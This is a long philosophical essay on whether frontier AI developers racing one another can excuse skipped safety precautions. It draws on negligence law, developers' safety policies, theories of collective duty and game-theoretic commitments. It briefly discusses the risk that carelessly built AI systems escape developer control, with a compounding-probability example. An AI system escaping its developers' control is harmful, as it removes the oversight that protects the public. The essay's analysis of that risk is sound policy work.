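Developers that all skip the same safety test can each defend themselves by pointing to industry practice, but American courts have held since a 1932 shipping case that common practice does not settle whether someone was negligent. In 1928, two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Only one line on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers, and the rest left it to their crews to bring their own.

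In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a decent radio receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices. He accepted that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but said courts have the final say. In his view, some precautions matter so much that omitting them is not excused even if everyone does it.

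Hand's principle was broader than the facts of his case. By his own account some tugs had receivers and some did not, and the trial judge had found that nearly all did, so the court was not really condemning an entire industry. American courts have adopted the principle anyway. Outside medicine, they generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care that the other side can rebut.

In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula. A precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer 50 million dollars and cut the chance of a 100-billion-dollar disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The expected saving is 200 million dollars, so the developer should do the testing. But if the developer would also lose 300 million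 dollars in sales to quicker rivals, the burden seems to rise to 350 million, and the testing no longer seems worthwhile.

Competition makes the burden look bigger than it is. The rivals gain most of what the developer loses, so for society as a whole the testing still costs little more than 50 million dollars. And if courts held every developer to the same standard, nobody would lose many sales by meeting it. A corner that everyone cuts only because everyone else does is one that a court has good reason to stop them all from cutting. (This works less well if some rivals are beyond the court's reach.)

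Hand was writing about devices that anybody could buy, whereas some AI safeguards do not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research institute RAND on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. RAND judged the level of security needed to keep out the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". A developer can't be negligent for lacking a safeguard that nobody can build. But going ahead without it may still be negligent, because the developer could hold back, just as some tugs took shelter in 1928.

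Negligence law is a limited remedy because courts usually award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a real catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI statute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this with approval but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). As a moral standard, however, reasonable care applies before anything has gone wrong, and a developer can choose to meet it without waiting for a court.

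### What a developer can do by itself

A developer can tell the public what it knows about the dangers of its own systems without anyone's cooperation. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This promise is valuable because a company that relies on the replacement argument will be tempted to report only the risk it adds.

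Competition limits even this duty. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had recently sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted version, thought the public version understated the speed-up and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic withheld some material because it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but any company with something awkward to hide could give it too. A reasonable solution is to let an outsider read the whole report and publish a verdict, which a developer can also arrange without other developers' cooperation.

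A developer can also refrain from lobbying against rules that would bind everyone. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each developer does better when all show restraint than when all race. A developer that says only its rivals prevent it from slowing down should therefore welcome a rule that slows them all, unless it thinks the rule is bad. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues that the companies instead stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. If he is right, the race excuses them no more than gambling losses excuse a debtor who cannot pay.

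The charge doesn't fit every company equally. In *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, Amodei (2026) called voluntary action by companies a "no-brainer" but wanted governments to keep to limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones. By November, Amodei was proposing a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic also promises that whenever it justifies going ahead partly by what rivals are doing, it will report the steps it took to warn the public and encourage regulation. Researchers can check whether a company has kept a promise like that.

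Finally, a developer can state the conditions under which it would slow down. It gives up very little by doing so, and rivals and governments then know what they would have to do for that to happen. Developers' published safety frameworks are the natural place for these conditions, although they also set out conditions under which the developer would relax its safeguards.

### Clauses about careless rivals

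OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon counts as High, and OpenAI will not release it without strong safeguards. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI has since called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

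OpenAI's post about updating the framework says the company may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

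Anthropic has had a clause of this kind since 2023, and has widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the history in a footnote. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version allowed this if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment that these clauses had qualified, which was to pause if it could not make its models acceptably safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

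Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds commitments that depend on how competitors behave. Several of these concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
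|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
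| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The appendix does not list the last of these situations, which falls under a general remark about unlisted cases. Yet structural risk is greatest in a close race with a careless competitor. It is also uncertain whether any of the commitments about highly capable models now apply. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models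 or give a date for their arrival.

Mowshowitz is scathing about the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the headline change is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would break. They also argue that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since the admission would have triggered a costly pause. But they think dropping the promise makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely.

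Their most important observation may be that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. For future dangers, it now begins with weaker safeguards, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to similar safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals, but it admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. When it doesn't know, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old one would have kept the strong ones.

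Whether a clause about rivals is defensible depends partly on how the harm would come about. If one company already offers an unguarded model that can help a terrorist with a weapon, a second unguarded model of the same ability adds fairly little danger. The risk that a system escapes its developer's control, however, can grow with each carelessly built system. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping, two bring a risk of almost 4 per cent, and five bring nearly 10. A rival's carelessness barely reduces the risk that a developer's own carelessness would add. So a developer might reasonably relax some of its safeguards against misuse after a rival's release, but that release would not excuse training a system that it could not control.

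Even for misuse, safeguards could weaken step by step. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, another may relax its own until they are only slightly better, and judge that the overall risk has barely changed. A third can then point to two rivals, so its own addition looks smaller still. Each can truthfully call its own step negligible, as Glover's bandits could, and the industry ends up a little above the standard of its least careful member. OpenAI's conditions guard against this better than an unconditional right to follow rivals would, because OpenAI has to announce the change and consider the total risk, though it would still be judging its own case. Anthropic at least requires its board, and a trust that helps choose the board, to approve a risk report when comparison with rivals played a major part in the decision to go ahead.

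### Handing the lead to someone worse

Anthropic warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up, which is much like the argument George's colleague made for taking the job. In its policy, Anthropic adds that the responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In September, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

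Amodei also thinks that a careful company in the lead can improve the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that if Anthropic's standards are still far too low, drawing others into both the race to the top and the race to develop AI is a bad trade, particularly since a company can set a good example from second place.

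This objection to restraint is serious, and how much danger a change of leader would add is partly a quantitative question. But the objection applies only to duties that would make a developer lose its lead. It does not justify concealing risks, lobbying against common rules, or neglecting safeguards that take little time or money.

A developer that stays in front to keep out someone worse also has to use its position to be more careful, which means giving up some of its lead. George's colleague wanted him in the laboratory because he would work more slowly than the other man, so the justification would be gone if George took the job and worked just as fast. There are signs that a developer can give up some of its lead. Less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly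 to improve security and the quality of its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

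OpenAI has paused training too. In its September coverage of the two pauses, Fortune (2026) described the companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. That motive isn't noble, but it suggests that a developer can hold back a little without being ruined, though a six-week pause is weaker evidence that it could hold back for a year.

Amodei also makes a concession that is in tension with the argument about careless rivals. He says that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Someone who cared only about who holds the lead would want the careful company to continue even then, because AI that could not be made safe might still be slightly less dangerous in careful hands. Amodei evidently accepts that there are things Anthropic should not build, whatever its rivals are doing.

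The argument is also harder for a developer to apply. George's colleague knew both chemists and could compare them, but a developer has to compare itself with companies whose safety work it sees mostly from outside, and it has a strong incentive to judge itself favorably. If five developers each stay in the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, and they are unlikely to find out which four while each keeps its thinking to itself.

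## The view that those who could act together must organise

Five developers that each believe they are the most careful could compare their safety work to find out which of them is right. Several philosophers think that people in such a position must do something like this because they have a duty to organise. Under this duty, each member of an unorganised group must help create a body or agreement that can act. Someone who accepts it can agree that only agents have duties and that the competitors together are not an agent, and still hold that each competitor is obliged to act.

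### Strangers on a train

The debate goes back to a 1970 paper by the American philosopher Virginia Held, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One of them pulls the smallest to the floor and starts to strangle him in full view of the rest. Nobody is in charge of the other five. Together they could stop the attack without much trouble, but they sit and watch. Held thought it could be reasonable to hold the five responsible as a collection, not just as individuals, if what to do would have been obvious to any reasonable person.

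Held also discussed a case where the right action isn't obvious. Three passers-by find a man trapped and bleeding under a collapsed building. They can free him only by working together, but they disagree about how to do it, and he dies while they argue. Held did not blame them for failing to use the right method, since a reasonable person might not have known what it was. She thought they might still be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could choose a method.

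Frontier developers are more like the passers-by. They know about the danger, but it is not obvious whether they should stop training larger models, limit how fast AI can improve itself, or concentrate on security. Anthropic also fears that a badly designed slowdown would help the least careful company. Held's argument therefore suggests that developers could be to blame for having no way to decide, but it doesn't show that they are to blame for failing to pause together. In Held's second case, disagreement is the reason to organise, though developers sometimes give it as a reason to wait.

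Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, also thinks that strangers can deserve blame for failing to team up, provided they had the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. He considers this knowledge, not organisation, central to collective agency. By that standard, it would be hard to blame the developers for not carrying out a detailed plan that none of them has, but easier to blame them for not meeting to make one.

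### Taking steps towards a group that can act

Held was mainly interested in blame after the event. Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), asked what people in an unorganised group ought to do beforehand. She accepts that only agents can have duties, so an unorganised group can have none, and she doubts that an individual can have a duty to do something that only an organised group could do. But each individual can take steps towards forming an organised group, and Collins calls the duty to take them a "collectivisation duty". Once the group exists, it is an agent and has the duty to do the thing itself.

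Collins argues that individuals have a duty to organise, but her reasons also apply to companies and governments, because they too are agents that make decisions. States that form a coalition to restrain AI would be taking the same kind of step.

The duty arises when something morally important needs doing, only a group could do it, and no such group exists. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Collins's 2019 book *Group Duties* adds the condition that no other group is better able to meet the moral demand. The members of the unorganised group then have "a duty to be responsive to the others", and should aim either to produce the outcome directly or to form a group that can.

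That condition gives developers an excuse, since they can say that governments are better able to slow a race. This would probably be true of a government that had authority over every frontier developer and knew what to require of them. But the developers answer to different governments, and they know more than any of those governments about how their models are built and tested. A developer also can't use this excuse while it lobbies to keep regulators from acting.

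Suppose that developer A writes to its four rivals and offers to help set up a body to agree on common limits and check that everyone keeps them. B and C say they will join, D says it is thinking about it, and E does not answer. A has made a start, but it can't then go back to racing. Being responsive means meeting B and C, finding out what D is waiting for, and perhaps changing the plan if E will never join. D has not done its duty by thinking about the offer, because this gives the others nothing to respond to. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins similarly argues that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately.

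The duty to organise does not require a company to slow down while it waits for replies, so it is much less demanding than unilateral restraint. A meeting takes almost no effort, and a conditional commitment does not reduce a company's lead unless the others accept it. It is therefore hard to argue that the duty demands a large and futile sacrifice. But a company could go on taking easy steps like these for years, so a sensible reading of the duty would count only steps that the company has reason to expect will make an effective body more likely. Rival developers were attempting to organise when they called for restraint in September 2026, and people can judge those calls by whether they made such a body more likely.

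How much the developers must do depends on which game they are playing. In an assurance game, an honest signal that rivals can check may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developers would have to create a body that could penalise any developer that stopped cooperating, or get a government to impose the penalties.

### Duties that people hold together

Some philosophers think that Collins concedes too much. When the trapped man dies, it seems natural to say that the three passers-by ought to have freed him, and not only that each should have tried harder to reach an agreement. Bill Wringe defended this view in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) by distinguishing between who has an obligation and who it is addressed to. An obligation must be addressed to agents because it has to guide somebody's conduct. But Wringe argued that a group as a whole can have an obligation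 that is addressed to its members, so the group needs no procedure of its own. He thought that even the population of the world could have obligations in this way.

Anne Schwenkenbecher takes a position between the two. In *The limits of joint duties* (2014), she discusses random groups, which have no established way of making decisions and no identity apart from their members. She argues that the members can hold a duty jointly, rather than as a group agent or as separate individuals, but only if they are able to act jointly. In an earlier paper, she rejected Wringe's claim about humanity because several billion people cannot act jointly to end poverty. A few chief executives who can contact one another directly probably can act jointly, so on her view they might share a duty to slow the AI race even if their customers do not.

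In reply, Collins agrees with much of what Schwenkenbecher wants the members of such groups to do, but she denies that they hold one duty between them and disagrees about how they should reason. Schwenkenbecher wants them to "we-reason", which roughly means that each member asks what they should do together and then does their own part. Someone who "I-reasons" asks what it is best to do given what the others will probably do.

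The two ways of reasoning can lead a developer to opposite choices. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, joint restraint gives the two developers the highest total payoff, so a developer that we-reasons will restrain itself in either game. One that I-reasons about its own payoffs will race in the prisoner's dilemma, and will also race in the assurance game if it thinks its rival is more likely to race than not. But we-reasoning is dangerous when only one developer does it, because a developer that restrains itself while its rival races gets 1, its worst payoff in either game, and the race goes on. Collins points out that I-reasoning often leads an agent to persuade others to join in. A developer that expects its rivals to race can conclude by I-reasoning alone that the most useful thing it can do is change their minds.

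The dispute is still open. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Gunnar Björnsson challenges Collins's defence of her two main claims: that a group needs a decision procedure before it can have duties, and that talk of duties held by a group without one really refers to each member's duties of coordination. If Björnsson is right, the frontier developers as a group might have a duty that they are failing to fulfil. On Collins's view, only the individual companies have duties, and each may or may not be doing enough to bring the others together.

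Anyone who believes in joint duties has to explain how to tell what a loose group is able to do. *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith 2012) addresses this problem and what a collective's obligation means for its members. It is not enough that every member could do its part, because the parts may work only if everyone does them. Suppose a slowdown needs all five developers, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of going through with it. The chance that all five do is about 33 per cent. If each developer's chance rises to 95 per cent, the chance of success rises to about 77 per cent. An unorganised group might therefore be unable to count on a result that the same companies could usually achieve with a contract and inspectors. This is an objection to saying that the developers already have a joint duty to slow down, but it is also a reason for them to organise.

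The objection that joint restraint is infeasible helps some developers more than others. If restraint by five companies is infeasible only because two refuse, the other three can honestly say they are unable to bring it about, but the two cannot, because their own refusal is the obstacle.

### Responsibility without blame

Held's passers-by can all see the man under the rubble, but the political theorist Iris Marion Young wanted an account for cases where thousands or millions of people contribute to a harm that few of them ever see. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which organised a chain of small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80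 countries. Workers' wages often came to less than 6 per cent of the price in the shop.

The factory owners in Young's account defend themselves much as AI developers do. They say that competitors constantly try to undercut them, that they are close to insolvency, and that they cannot afford better ventilation or time off. The governments of some poor countries say that enforcing their labour laws would drive investors elsewhere. Young thought these constraints were often real. She also thought that a retailer or shopper at the far end of the supply chain could not say the workers' conditions were none of their business.

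Under the usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young called the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Young kept this model for thugs who beat workers and managers who break the law. She added the social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility mostly concerns the future. People can fulfil it only by acting with others, since a single shopper who refuses to buy the clothes will change nothing in the factories. The workers share it too, because they know the conditions and have the strongest interest in improving them.

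Young left out blame for several reasons. Nobody can trace one worker's exhaustion to one customer's shirt. Blaming the worst factory tends to let everyone else off, and when one factory closes, she thought, two more are likely to open elsewhere. People who feel accused also look for excuses or for somebody else to accuse, which makes it harder to start working together. Erck's *Taking responsibility responsibly* quotes Young's summary: "Political responsibility seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results."

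In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), Ting-An Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen applied this model to bias in AI, with health care as their main example. They argued that AI systems interact with existing inequalities to put some groups at an unfair disadvantage, and that everyone who takes part in the process shares responsibility for reforming it. Young defined structural injustice as a situation in which large categories of people face a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others gain power or resources. Bias in AI fits this definition better than a race between developers does, because an AI catastrophe might kill the developers along with everyone else. But the gains and dangers of the race are still unevenly spread. Investors in a frontier developer may become very rich if things go well, while most of the people who would suffer if things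 went badly own no shares and had no say in the race.

Young's reasons for dropping blame also apply less strongly to frontier developers. Investigators could establish what each of five companies built, what it knew at the time and which tests it skipped, but they would find it much harder to work out how much one user's subscription added to the danger.

### Dividing up the duty

In *Responsibility for Justice*, which appeared in 2011, five years after her death, Young suggested four considerations to help people decide what to do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility for Justice* summarises them. Power is influence over the process that does the harm. Privilege matters because people who benefit from that process can usually change their habits more easily. Interest is what someone stands to gain from a change, which is why victims have a responsibility too. Collective ability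 is the capacity to mobilise others, for instance through an organisation that already exists. For five participants in the AI race, the four might come out like this:

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Sets its own pace and can negotiate with rivals | Gains a great deal from AI, and can spare people to negotiate | Divided: it wants to win, but a disaster could ruin it too | High: the leading companies are few and know one another |
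| **Chip maker** | Supplies rival developers, and might help them to check on one another | Profits whichever developer wins | Mostly against a slowdown, which could cut its sales | Moderate: there are few such companies, but they compete |
| **Investor** | Can attach conditions to its money if its stake is large | Can often afford a lower return | Divided, especially if it owns parts of several rivals | Moderate, through shareholder groups |
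| **Employee** | Small alone, but larger for senior researchers | Well paid, though speaking up may cost a job | Shares the danger, and may own stock | High: colleagues can speak or refuse together |
| **User** | Very small | Enjoys the product, and can often switch to another | Shares the danger | Low, unless a campaign or consumer group exists |

Nobody could add these four considerations up into a score. Young said in 2005 that power helps to distinguish degrees of responsibility, but *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice* (Browne, 2024) quotes a passage from her later book in which she says that people should not try to divide and measure what they share. The considerations are more useful for showing each participant what kind of help it could give. A developer could propose an agreement. A chip maker could work on ways to detect secret training runs, which would make an agreement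 easier to verify. An investor with stakes in several rivals could press them all to accept the same terms. Employees have already organised once, to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. For a user, joining a campaign or writing to a politician is a better use of time than cancelling a subscription.

The considerations can conflict, as they do for the chip maker, which has a good deal of power and privilege but an interest in keeping the race going. That interest makes it less likely to act but does not reduce its responsibility. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, puts even more weight on power and argues that agents are responsible for unjust structures because, as people shaped by those structures, they are able to transform them. That argument would apply to a chip maker that has done nothing unusual but could do a great deal.

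Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, argues that people are accountable for structures through their social roles, because a structure consists of people performing their roles. This accountability does not depend on whether one person's performance makes a causal difference, which answers an employee who objects that the company would hire someone else and the race would go on as before. No role comes with complete instructions, so each person has some freedom to interpret it. A researcher could decide, for example, that a good researcher insists on publishing bad test results. Lenczewska and Yuan use Zheng's account to answer the charge, which they attribute to effective altruists, that a focus on structures excuses individuals from everything but politics. They reply that the duty takes more commitment than these critics suppose. For employees of a frontier developer,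 it would affect how they do their jobs as well as how they vote.

### Whether a duty without blame can be put off

Young's model leaves a developer free to organise next year instead of this year. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, objected that if a person has a responsibility and does not take it up, then "when the relevant time passes, she is guilty". Nussbaum thought this followed from what "ought" means. If she is wrong and nobody is ever guilty, a developer can pass up every opportunity to organise and start each year with the same duty and nothing held against it.

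Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends the logic of Young's position. Young's responsibility could always refer to what is still to be done, just as "tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday without contradiction. But Smyth objects that human beings could not live by such a concept. Feelings like guilt and shame motivate much of moral life, and people who learn that they have contributed to a serious harm will have these feelings even if they are told they are not to blame. Young allowed people to criticise those who do nothing, but Smyth sees no social or psychological difference between criticism and blame.

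As evidence, Smyth cites four ways that Young says people avoid responsibility. They claim that outside forces leave them no choice, that their own contribution makes no difference, that they have more immediate duties to the people around them, or that the job belongs to somebody else. Smyth thinks people say these things to stop feeling bad. An AI company can make all four claims by citing competition, the small effect of a lone pause, its obligations to staff and shareholders, and the role of government. Any of these claims may be true in a given case, but a company that makes all of them, one after another, is probably trying to justify carrying on.

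Browne offers a different reply to Nussbaum. She imagines Rosa, who rents a home in London so she can get to work, and thereby plays a tiny part in a housing market that leaves other people homeless. Rosa plays a similar part in thousands of other injustices, and if she were guilty of every one she did not fight, politics would become impossible. Browne suggests that Rosa has an imperfect responsibility, which lets her choose her causes and do what she reasonably can.

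That is convincing about Rosa, but a frontier developer is in a different position. Racing is a large part of what the company does, rather than one of thousands of remote processes it happens to touch, and it employs people full-time to think about the danger. An imperfect responsibility also leaves someone free to choose how and when to help, but not to do nothing at all. It allows someone to give to famine relief instead of cancer research, but a person who has never given anything to anybody can't claim to be still choosing. So Nussbaum's objection succeeds against Young's model as a rule for developers, even if Browne is right that it asks too much of ordinary citizens. The objection is particularly strong if AI is improving quickly, since an opportunity to organise may not come again.

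Others would bring blame back by widening the idea of liability. Barry and Macdonald argue in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* that Young demanded too strict a causal connection. Ten people who push a rock onto a car can all be liable for the damage, they write, even if any five could have moved it. In their view, liability depends on whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm and avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. When judging what a person could have done, they include abilities the person could have acquired with reasonable effort. This makes it harder for developers to excuse themselves by saying they lack the means to coordinate. If they could have built those means over several years and did not try, the lack is partly their own doing.

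An example from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni fits the duty to organise even better. Fifty million people each have a switch that turns on the lights at home and also sends an imperceptible current to a man wired to a torture machine. Together, the currents cause him severe pain. Nobody can have light without contributing, and the only way out is for the householders to organise and rewire the network. Sangiovanni thinks that people who know this and do nothing are at fault. Browne replies that the wiring connects them to the harm too directly for this to be structural injustice, in which no one can trace the harm to particular people. A race between five AI companies lies somewhere between the two. The path from any one model to a future disaster is uncertain, but only five companies are involved, and the people running them know a good deal about how their actions could contribute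 to one.

### Pure, avoidable and deliberate

McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, thinks that Young paid too little attention to power. Social structures reward some choices and make others expensive, but they don't force anyone to choose, and powerful agents have more room than others to choose differently. McKeown therefore distinguishes three cases:

- Structural injustice is *pure* when nobody intended it or could have foreseen it, and no agent has the capacity to put it right.
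- It is *avoidable* when people could foresee it and agents with the capacity to put it right fail to do so.
- It is *deliberate* when powerful agents who could put it right keep it going because they benefit from it.

Young's favourite example was Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although nobody has set out to harm her. McKeown calls this injustice avoidable, because landlords could charge less and governments could do much more. For instance, a legal aid programme for families in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases between 2005 and 2008. McKeown considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice, because global clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap and write weak standards for their own industry. She doubts that any structural injustice is pure, but her best candidate is climate change, on the view that stopping it would require a new economic system.

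The labels matter because McKeown's agents, unlike Young's, can be morally responsible for failing to act, and may deserve blame. An AI race between a few companies is not pure, if only because they can foresee the danger and many of their leaders have publicly warned about it. Whether it is avoidable depends on what counts as the capacity to put it right. Zheng stresses that corporations and governments face competitive pressure too, and that no single agent, however powerful, can transform an oppressive structure. McKeown's definition makes better sense if it includes what several agents could do together, since she names landlords among those who could change things in a housing crisis, though no single landlord could solve one. If it required one agent that could end the race alone, a contest between five equal companies might not count as avoidable, even if the five could end it by signing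 an agreement. On the broader reading, the race is avoidable as long as the developers could reach and maintain an agreement, or governments could impose one.

The race is harder to describe as deliberate, because no AI company profits from a catastrophe in the way a clothing company profits from low wages. But a company could deliberately keep the competition going because it expects to win or because common rules would cost it money. If Max Tegmark is right that AI companies spent years stalling regulation, some of them have behaved rather like the clothing companies, although they would hate to see the disaster they made more likely. McKeown thinks that people may deserve blame for trying to keep an injustice going even when events do not turn out as they planned. Since the companies have not all behaved alike, the race may be deliberate for some and merely avoidable for others.

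Browne describes how harms can move over time from structural injustice to ordinary fault as people learn to trace them. Fifty years ago, most people who burned fuel did not know they were changing the climate, and now they do. She notes that the reverse could happen if people hand decisions to neural networks whose workings nobody can follow. Critch and Russell's Production Web would be such a change. By the time it became dangerous, nobody would be in a position to call a meeting, so it would come much closer to McKeown's idea of a pure injustice. The duty to organise is easiest to fulfil while the leading developers are few and people still run them.

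## The view that developers must agree among themselves

Frontier developers could fulfil the duty to organise by signing an agreement that limits how fast they develop AI and specifies who checks compliance. On this view, the industry has a collective duty to reduce the risk, and each company must help make the agreement and then keep it. Signing would also create obligations between rivals that don't exist now, since a developer that races today breaks no promise to the others. If a developer promises restraint, waits until its rivals slow down, and then races, it has cheated them and can no longer defend itself by saying that they would have gone ahead anyway.

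### Why the industry might be best placed

Small groups find it easier to agree. Five companies form ten pairs that have to trust each other, while a hundred would form 4,950. The leading developers are also better placed than any legislature to say which limits would slow the most dangerous parts of their work.

They also share a good deal of knowledge about the risk. John Schulman wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when each company knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game, where a developer that fears a disaster may still race because it believes its rivals do not fear one. That belief is harder to hold once senior people at those rivals have signed a public statement.

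Companies can also move faster than legislatures. Thirty-three days after its chief executive proposed the idea, Anthropic announced that outside evaluators had started work in its offices, and few bills become law that quickly. But admitting six evaluators is a small step compared with delaying a model that customers are waiting for, so the example is weak evidence of how quickly companies would agree on something expensive.

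### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked when rival AI companies would cooperate on safety. (Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time.) Customers, courts and regulators normally give a company reasons to make its products safe. The paper argued that these incentives may be too weak in AI, which leaves the companies with a collective action problem. It identified five factors that make cooperation more likely in such problems.

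Each factor corresponds to a number in the assurance game. With the payoffs given earlier, a developer should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The table shows how that threshold moves when one payoff changes by half a point for both developers.

| Factor | Meaning | Change | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will cooperate | None to the payoffs | 50% (but each is likelier to pass it) |
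| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | 4 to 4.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Restraint costs less if the rival races | 1 to 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 3 to 2.5 | 40% |
| Shared downside | A joint race is worse for both | 2 to 1.5 | 33% |

With these numbers, reducing a developer's loss if the others don't cooperate helps more than increasing the gain from successful cooperation. Developers can reduce that loss by starting with short, reversible steps, since a company that slows down alone for a month loses much less than one that does so for a year.

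Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about the chances of cooperation, working together on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. Oversight probably does the most to give a company good reason to believe that its rivals will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, the companies would also need to make racing while the others hold back less rewarding than joint restraint.

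### How conditional commitments work

A conditional commitment can do this if the developers can catch cheating quickly. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each developer gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 1 if it holds back alone. Suppose A and B agree to hold back for a year, and each will race again as soon as it catches the other racing. If B cheats from the first day and A notices after a fraction *d* of the year, B averages 4*d* + 2(1 − *d*), or 2 + 2*d*. B would get 3 by keeping the agreement, so it gains by cheating from the start only if A takes more than half a year to notice. A averages 2 − *d* if B cheats, so fast detection also limits what an honest developer can lose.

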